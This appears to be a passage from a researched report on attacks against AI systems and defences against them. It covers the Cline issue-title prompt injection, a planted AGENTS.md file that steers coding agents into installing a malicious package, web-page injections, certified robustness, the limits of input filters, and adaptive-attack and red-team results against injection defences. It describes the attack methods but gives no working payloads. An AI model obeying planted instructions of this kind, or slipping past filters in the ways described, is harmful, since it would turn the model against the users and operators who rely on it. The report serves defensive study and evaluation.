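The agent could read Cline's source code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions. However, it shared a cache of temporary files with the program that published Cline's nightly test version. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, causing GitHub to delete the legitimate files, and then put doctored files in their place. The nightly program would load these files and run the attacker's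 code, which could then steal the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for publishing the official version.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting a substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. But when Cline replaced its credentials, someone deleted the wrong one for npm, the public library from which developers install JavaScript software. On 17 February, an unknown person used the credential that should have been deleted to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline replaced this version about eight hours later.

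Khan at first called prompt injection the intruder's most obvious way in but couldn't be sure, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still qualifies the claim with "reportedly". The best evidence is a deleted bug report that Bargury (2026) recovered from an archive and describes in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. The report's title closely matched the one Khan had been testing in a public project. Someone had filed the report on 28 January, less than four weeks after Khan's tests and well before he published. The same account had just attacked a test project where the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. Bargury concludes that the intruder was probably a bug hunter making a point.

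The damage was limited. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads before the package was withdrawn, though the number of machines may be lower because one computer can download a package several times. Cline found no stolen user data and describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. This description understates the risk, because OpenClaw is an agent with full access to the system and users had not asked for it. The same route could also have delivered malware. Cline has since stopped using AI to sort bug reports and eliminated its long-lived npm credentials.

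The injected title was only the first step. The attack also relied on the shared cache, and the publication on 17 February would have failed if Cline had deleted the right credential. It is therefore hard to say how much of the harm to attribute to the manipulated input, and the same will probably be true of other attacks on agents that work inside larger systems.

A later case involved coding agents on developers' own computers. Many of these agents look in their working folder for a file of standing instructions, which is named AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex. A website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without asking. The vendor Forever Security found one on a customer's computer, written as 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines, with an order to install a malicious package. Forever's software blocked the package, and npm has since removed it, according to Help Net Security's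 *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's computer. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, but when the folder was trusted, it obeyed in more than 90% of the vendor's own tests. It also changed computer-wide settings so that every later session would run the attacker's command.

Researchers have published many more attacks on AI agents than anyone has traced to criminals. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four teams successfully attacked AI agents, including Claude's browser extension, in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

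### Attacks in the wild

Individual cases don't show how common attacks are. In April 2026, Google published a study that tried to measure this for public web pages. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each, for phrases typical of attacks, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results. Both checks were needed because most of the initial hits were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

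Most of the remaining injections were not criminal. Some website owners played pranks, such as telling visiting assistants to change their tone. Others wanted assistants to add useful context to a summary, recommend their business over competitors, or stay off the site. One site lured AI readers to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of injections that aimed to steal data, and some that told the assistant to delete all files on the user's computer, which Google thought was unlikely to work. It saw little use of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

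Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. The figure is hard to interpret because Google does not give the counts, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 would produce the same percentage as one from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. The study misses most social media, unusual wording and all private channels, including the emails used in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. It is decent evidence that people are experimenting, but it cannot show how many assistants followed the instructions.

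Security vendors report more serious attempts, though they also sell protection against them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. This evidence is vendor telemetry, which is data a company collects through its own products or monitoring. It shows that someone attempted the attack, but not that any agent made a payment. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for such attacks. If so, Google's finding of low sophistication could soon be out of date, and Google itself expects the attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication.

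### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The research described in the previous section devotes much effort to gradients. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do the same. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also examined the phishing pages mentioned earlier, which had left a commercial detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and the hundred deliberately evasive ones used decades-old tricks.

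A 2021 contest suggests why. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, which is how researchers usually measure an attack's difficulty. The winners used 320 queries but submitted their solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, an expert's working hours may cost more than a few hundred queries, yet of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave a cost in money and none accounted for human effort. Real attackers also have to get past defences other than the model. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries.

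The phishing evidence has a gap because the sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. It would have excluded any page that an attacker had optimised so well that the detector confidently classified it as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Later work has not settled whether criminals use gradient attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks on systems that look for intruders in network traffic, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and so adds no new evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points to an attacker who computes no gradients but tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This might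 produce much the same file as a gradient attack, so defenders cannot ignore gradient attacks even if criminals don't use them.

The incidents since 2023 mostly fit the finding. The Cline intruder copied a sentence, and the planted AGENTS.md file used boring prose because agents tend to refuse a short request to install a package. This is hardly surprising, since plain instructions often work on language models.

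In the Cline case, the intruder copied a sentence that a researcher had written. Attackers can skip the difficult part of an attack once somebody else has done it. Similarly, Skylight had to study the Cylance product carefully to find text that would bypass it, but after that anyone could paste the text into a file. Sophisticated research therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because attackers use simple means, although it makes sense to test those means first.

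### What nobody has counted

No reliable figure exists for the total losses from manipulated inputs. Even for single cases, the available numbers measure something other than losses, such as the face value of invoices or a package's download count.

These attacks are probably under-reported, but nobody knows by how much. EchoLeak instructed the assistant not to mention the email, and ShadowLeak could bypass the employer's own monitoring. A company that lost data this way might never find out, or might notice the loss without connecting it to an email. The Cline attack was discovered partly because the intruder published the result in a public library, where a security firm's monitoring detected it within minutes. Covert thefts leave no such trace, so the known cases probably overrepresent attacks that are easy to detect.

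Surveys of practitioners don't fill the gap, because they measure concern rather than count incidents. In 2022, a presentation of one such survey gave Apruzzese and colleagues the impression that practitioners didn't see adversarial attacks as much of a problem. By 2026, 87% of respondents to a World Economic Forum survey named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk, according to Collard. The two surveys asked different people about different things.

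The success rate of real attacks is also unknown. Calculating it requires both the number of attempts and the number that worked, and the available sources usually have at most one of these. Google counted injected instructions without knowing which assistants had read them. ID.me counted 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, but this excludes impostors it didn't detect. Testers can measure both numbers in a laboratory, but only for attacks they thought to try.

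## Can resistance to manipulated inputs be proved?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought to try. Researchers have proved that some neural networks resist some changes to their inputs. But most of these proofs cover changes far smaller than a real attacker would make. For language models, it is hard even to say what a proof should establish.

Researchers usually aim for the robustness certificate described earlier, a guarantee that the model's output stays the same for every input within a distance *r* of the original. They mostly measure distance in one of two ways. One is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of two grey levels (out of 255) allows every number in a picture to change by up to two. The other is the length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

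Trying every allowed input is infeasible. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each value may rise by one intensity level, fall by one or stay the same, there are already 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ pictures to check.

### Checking every case

Many networks are built from nodes that add up their weighted inputs and then apply a rule called a ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero. Each node therefore acts like a switch that is on or off. Once all the switches are fixed, the network is linear, and a standard technique called linear programming can quickly determine whether any allowed input gives a wrong output. An exact verifier covers all the possible switch settings, so with enough time it either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

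A network with *n* such nodes has up to 2ⁿ settings, which for 300 nodes is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Faster computers help only a little, because each extra node can double the work.

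The worst case doesn't always occur. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, leaves the switches undecided for as long as it can and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex proved properties of 300-node networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

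Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest among 13 of them. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and the contest allowed 116 seconds for each. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The organisers' set also included vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but the proposers had to shrink these to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

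### Working with ranges

**Bound propagation** saves time by giving up some precision. The verifier goes through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each node guaranteed to contain its value for every allowed input. If the bottom of the range for the right label's score is above the top of the range for every other label's score, the verifier has proved the property.

The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose an input lies between −1 and 1, two nodes both copy it, and a third node subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only each copy's range will compute a range of −2 to 2, because the ranges don't record that the copies are always equal. Such overestimates build up over many layers. If the software is correct, the method never certifies a false property, but it often fails to certify a true one.

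The winner of the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, tracks some of the relationships between nodes and, where the bounds are still too loose, splits the problem into cases. Developers can also train a network so that its ranges stay narrow, though this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues note that even with networks trained for the purpose, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. For one network, it timed out on 14% of the problems.

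Verifiers can also have bugs. Talluri (2026) mentions in *AUTO-ART* that one set of trick problems revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Another difficulty is that proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an input right at the edge between two labels can get a different answer in the deployed system. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's rules on rounding in 2026 but concede that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation.

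### Adding noise and taking a vote

**Randomised smoothing** does not require analysing the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for the following procedure.

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
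2. Run an ordinary classifier on all the copies and count its answers.
3. Return the most common answer, or abstain if the vote is too close. The guarantee applies to this vote and not to the original classifier.
4. From the counts, calculate a cautious low estimate *p*A of the winner's true share and a cautious high estimate *p*B of the runner-up's share.
5. Calculate the radius within which the winner cannot change:

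*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle. Likewise, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the cloud shifts slightly, and the old and new clouds still overlap almost completely, so the vote can change only by a limited amount, whatever the classifier. Cohen and colleagues identified the worst possible classifier for given vote shares, and even that one keeps the same winner until the change reaches length *R*. Because they assume nothing about the classifier, the method works for networks far too large for an exact verifier.

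Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), *p*A is 0.9, and *p*B is 0.1. Then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

Smoothing takes extra computing time and leaves a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a graphics card, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying almost ten times faster than standard smoothing. An operator who needs the answer but not the radius can use 100 copies and wait 0.15 seconds, but in Cohen and colleagues' test the system then abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can cause more abstentions, because a change just shorter than *R* can't alter the winner but can make the vote so close that the system keeps abstaining.

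### How much is 0.64?

If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, each value moves by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is 0.42 of a grey level. An ordinary image file can't store such a change because it records only whole levels. The attacker could instead move about 26,700 of the values, or 18%, by one level each.

The adversarial example that fooled GoogLeNet in 2014 changed every pixel value by roughly one grey level, which no human could see. For a picture of this size, the change has a length of about 1.5, so the certificate would not cover it.

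Larger manipulations fall far outside the certified radius. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels affects 1,200 values. If it changes each by half the scale, the length of the change is 17, or 27 times the certified radius. Turning a picture by a few degrees alters the values along every edge in it, so this will usually fall outside the radius too. Rewording an email doesn't change pixel values at all, and neither does adding video-game text to malware, as Skylight's researchers did.

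Researchers can also specify other kinds of change in the property they want to prove. One set of problems in the 2026 contest concerns a camera moving around a room. Its proposers describe the movements as tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres forward or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and the camera on a moving robot shakes far more than that.

### The best certified results

Researchers compare methods by **certified accuracy**, the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to the stated size can alter the answer.

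In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) obtained some of the best recent results with a method based on the **Lipschitz constant**, a limit *K* on how fast a model's score can change. If the sign of a score *f*(*x*) decides between two labels, no change shorter than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can flip the answer. The method needs no random votes, so its guarantee holds with certainty. The easy way to get *K* for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but twenty layers with a constant of 2 give a *K* of about a million and a radius too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues therefore built a network whose layers never stretch distances, so that *K* stays at 1, and scaled it to two billion parameters.

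The table shows their figures for LipNeXt and for BRONet, a leading model of the same type from 2025. The CNN-7 results come from Ladner and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has a thousand.

| Pictures | Allowed change | Model | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Length 0.14 | BRONet, 2025 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
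| ImageNet | Length 0.14 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.14 | BRONet, 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.14 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 0.42 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 grey levels per value | CNN-7, 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels per value | CNN-7, 2026 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

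For ImageNet at length 1, 22.4% is the best result among Lipschitz models but not overall. Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% in 2019 with smoothing, on 500 sampled pictures and with the small chance of error mentioned above. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for changes measured by length.

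The guarantees also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. To certify ImageNet pictures against changes of length 1, Hu and colleagues had to use a model that misclassifies 59% of unaltered pictures. Few operators would accept that error rate to stop an attack they may never face.

More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), doubling the number of training pictures adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 20 more points would take about 16 times the data. The same review reports a best *uncertified* robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, far above the 35.5% in the last row of the table. Uncertified robust accuracy is the share of pictures that models still classified correctly under the attacks researchers tried. The gap has no single explanation, because the two figures come from different models. Some of it may be robustness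 that the proof methods are too weak to confirm, and some may be due to attacks that nobody has found.

### Attacked inputs get certificates too

Researchers measure certified accuracy on test pictures for which they know the right answer. An operator doesn't know the right answer, or whether somebody has already tampered with the picture. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that, for this and other reasons, certified robustness does not yet imply security.

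Their central point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. If an attacker alters an image of a stop sign so that the model labels it "speed limit", and the altered image is far enough from any input with a different label, the model will certify the wrong answer. Even a model that gives every input the same label can certify all of them. An operator therefore can't use a certificate to tell whether an input has been manipulated. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already used this property, measuring the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius the classifier certifies for the wrong label.

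Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers. If a service reports that nothing within 0.64 of a picture changes the answer, an attacker can start searching just beyond that distance. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Attackers may also measure distance differently from the certificate, making small changes to every value or using rotations without keeping to a limit on length. Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", in which an organisation relies on the word "guarantee" and neglects its other defences.

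They accept, up to a point, the objection that even a partial guarantee is better than none, but they worry about how people will understand such a guarantee.

There is a stronger reply if the attacker cannot exceed the certified distance. Suppose the operator receives an altered picture *x′* with a certificate of radius *r*, and the attacker can't have moved it by *r* or more. Then the original picture *x* lies inside the certified region, and the model would have given it the same answer. The operator can therefore tell, without seeing the original, that the manipulation didn't change the answer. Cullen and colleagues agree that the guarantee holds against an attacker with such a limit. A certified wrong answer can then arise only if the model was also wrong about the clean picture or the attacker moved the picture by *r* or more. The remaining dispute is about whether anything limits the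 attacker to that distance, and nothing does when a stranger uploads a photograph.

### Inputs from sensors

For some sensors, physics and engineering do set a limit. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. A proof can cover a whole region of these numbers, such as every situation in which the other aircraft is beyond a certain distance. Such a proof doesn't rely on an original input or a small radius around it, so most of Cullen and colleagues' objections don't apply.

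The aerospace company Collins contributed another example to the contest, networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties to be proved include cases where 2 to 16 of the sensor readings are off by 5% to 40%. If engineers know that a working sensor is never off by more than 5%, and nobody else can tamper with the wiring, a proof for 5% covers every reading the network could receive from that sensor. Collins proposed the problems partly because aviation authorities will want this kind of assurance before they approve such software.

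However, the proof covers the network, not the accuracy of the readings it receives. If someone transmits a fake signal that puts the other aircraft far away, the network will output "clear of conflict", as proved. The fraudsters in Shanghai did something similar when they replaced a phone's camera feed with their own video. The security provided by a guarantee for bounded sensor inputs therefore depends on how well the sensor is protected.

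### What would a guarantee for text say?

Text lacks the obvious measure of distance that pictures have. "Do not pay this claim" and "Do now pay this claim" differ by one letter but mean the opposite. "Please send me the money" and "Kindly transfer the funds to my account" differ in most of their letters but ask for much the same thing. A guarantee based on the number of changed letters would treat the first pair as more similar than the second, even though the second pair is closer in meaning.

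Researchers have still tried to prove guarantees for text. Cullen and colleagues mention some based on **edit distance**, the number of symbols someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. Such a guarantee could show, for example, that changing ten characters in an email won't alter how a spam filter classifies it. But a fraudster who adds a sentence makes a hundred or more insertions, which that guarantee wouldn't cover.

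Another approach measures distance in meaning. For safeNLP, a set of problems in the 2026 contest, the proposers took sentences that a chatbot must recognise reliably, such as users asking whether they are talking to a robot. They generated variants of each sentence by adding typing errors, replacing words and rephrasing. An existing language model turned each variant into a list of numbers representing its meaning, shortened to 30 numbers for the contest. The proposers then drew the smallest box around all the variants and asked the verifiers to prove that a small classifier gives the same output everywhere in the box.

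The proof covers infinitely many points, but it may not cover the next sentence a user types, because a phrasing the proposers didn't generate may fall outside the box. It also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is much larger than the classifier and could itself be fooled. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers of this kind as filters in front of larger systems.

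A more basic problem for an assistant such as the insurer's is that its summary has to depend on the email, so a guarantee that the output stays the same is no use. The insurer wants a guarantee that nothing in an email can cause the assistant to send out another customer's file. That requirement concerns who may give orders and cannot be expressed as a distance. The software around a model can enforce some rules of this type by controlling where data may flow, without any proof about the model.

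The size and design of language models make proofs even harder. Hu and colleagues certified a network with two billion parameters, so size alone need not rule out a certificate. But they avoided attention, the mechanism language models use to relate words to each other, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### Limits on input filters

Many operators put a filter in front of a language model to block suspicious text. Some limits on these filters follow from logic or cryptography, but each depends on assumptions that an operator may be able to avoid.

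The simplest limit is that a filter seeing only text cannot distinguish identical messages, however much computing power it has. A customer might write to the insurer, "I have moved. Please send a copy of my policy to the address below." A fraudster pretending to be that customer can send exactly the same words. The filter must treat both emails the same way, so it either blocks the customer or lets the fraudster through. If it can also check who sent the email and whether the customer has confirmed the move, it may be able to tell the two apart.

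A different limit applies if the assistant runs programs that arrive in its input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. The same is true of most other questions about what a program will eventually do, including whether it will delete a file. So no filter can be right about every program. This result assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the filter must never allow a harmful program or block a harmless one. An operator can avoid this limit by blocking all programs, but that also blocks the harmless ones.

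Cryptography also limits what a filter can detect if it uses less computing than the model it protects. An attacker can lock an instruction in a mathematical puzzle that takes, for example, ten seconds of computing to solve, then ask the assistant to solve it and follow the instruction. A filter that has one second per message can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the instruction from a harmless message locked in the same way.

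This argument assumes that puzzles of this kind have no shortcut, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the assistant has more computing time than the filter, can solve the puzzle, and will obey the result. Finally, it assumes that the operator cannot ban unreadable text. An insurer probably could, because very few people submit encrypted claims. The attacker might then try to hide the locked message in the word choices of a normal letter, but this works only if the assistant can recover it.

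These arguments all rule out a filter that is always right, but they allow for one that catches 99 attacks in 100 and rarely blocks an honest customer. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular filter does that.

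## Can testing show that a system resists attack?

Testers usually run a collection of known attacks against a filter or an assistant and count the successes. The collection is easy to reuse, and two vendors who use the same one can compare their results. But it measures resistance to attacks written earlier, often against a different system. The developer may have trained the model on these attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker who fails with one attack will try another.

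*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks with both fixed and adaptive injections. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of the tasks, depending on the agent. An automated search then revised each failed injection based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts per task. This raised the success rate to 31% for the most resistant agent, Claude Sonnet 5, and to 95% for the least resistant, Kimi K2. The fixed injections had ranked these two agents in the wrong order, succeeding on 0.6% of tasks for Kimi K2 and 2.1% for Sonnet 5.

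In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already circumvented a series of published defences for image classifiers. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen newer defences, whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

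All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks on text work as described earlier and need access to the model's weights.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
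- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, over many generations.
- In human red-teaming, people attack the system themselves to find its weaknesses.

For each defence, the team chose the attack families that seemed most likely to succeed. They tested eight of the defences with a search attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks such as managing a Slack workspace or booking travel. For seven of these, the table compares the search attack, which had up to 800 attempts per case, with AgentDojo's single fixed template. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the defence in place.

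| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text, so that the model can tell it from instructions | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
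| Protect AI | Filter | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any of the defences helped. The adaptive attack shows that some did. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut its success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%, although Nasr and colleagues believe that an attacker with a larger budget would also break these combinations. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. (The Protect AI success rates leave out some cases, so they are not quite comparable with the others.)

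The five defences not in the table did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a successor to the SecAlign defence described earlier, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and another defence, Data Sentinel. Against the two jailbreak defences, attacks succeeded 100% of the time for Circuit Breakers and 96% to 98% for RPO.

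Against the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about the defence. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacking model had full information about how MELON works.

These percentages don't predict what a criminal would achieve. The attackers had ample computing power, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider normally can't. Nasr and colleagues studied whether the defences could be broken but not how hard it was. They also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any outside text, because most of the attacks could not have worked on them.

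### Human attackers

For the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for 40 challenges, watched the agent react and tried again, and every challenge was beaten by at least one person.

The search attack and the competition shared 29 scenarios. The competitors together succeeded in all of them, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the competitors, because a scenario counted as broken if any of several hundred people broke it, whereas the search had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search attack beat the other two. Still, a tester who relies only on software will miss attacks that people find. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) had already reported that people using multi-turn conversations succeeded more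 than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks broke less than 10% of the time.

Success rates from competitions can mislead in the other direction. In one challenge, 9.3% of the submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. The filter can hardly have helped the attackers. More likely, different people made the attempts, or the same people had improved. Nasr and colleagues themselves warn that an average over competitors of very different skill is a poor guide to what a good attacker can do.

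### What further attempts add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how attackers' success grows with the number of attempts. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each played both attacker and defender. In each of 21 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the defender do something specific, such as reveal a previous user's password or accept a conference paper with low review scores. Each of the nine attacker-defender pairings played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time, as an assistant does when a new email arrives.

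| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have found two of the three models flawless. The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so 15 rounds don't show a ceiling either. (The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

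The attackers gained from learning as well as from having more tries. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they couldn't. Memory also helps the defender, so an assistant that treats every email as new is at a disadvantage. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember the earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31%.

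### A public competition

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. The attacker's text was in an email, file or web page that the agent had to read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user gave no sign of it.

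The competitors succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had more information than most outside attackers would, because they saw the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to provoke.

The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission, because competitors could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports an even wider gap for Gray Swan's competitions, where attackers broke 100% of the agents but only about one chat in 25 led to a violation.

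The organisers wanted to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models to keep it current. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they held several more rounds up to August 2026.

### What developers report

Some AI developers publish prompt injection results in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Each figure below is the share of attacks or scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within the stated number of attempts. The figures come from different tests, so only the two rows for 15 attempts are directly comparable.

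| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | not given | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
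| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google's adaptive attacker | not given | 40% within 150 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the comparison between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic published for the launch of its own model. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) quotes Google's figure from the Gemini 4 safety report.

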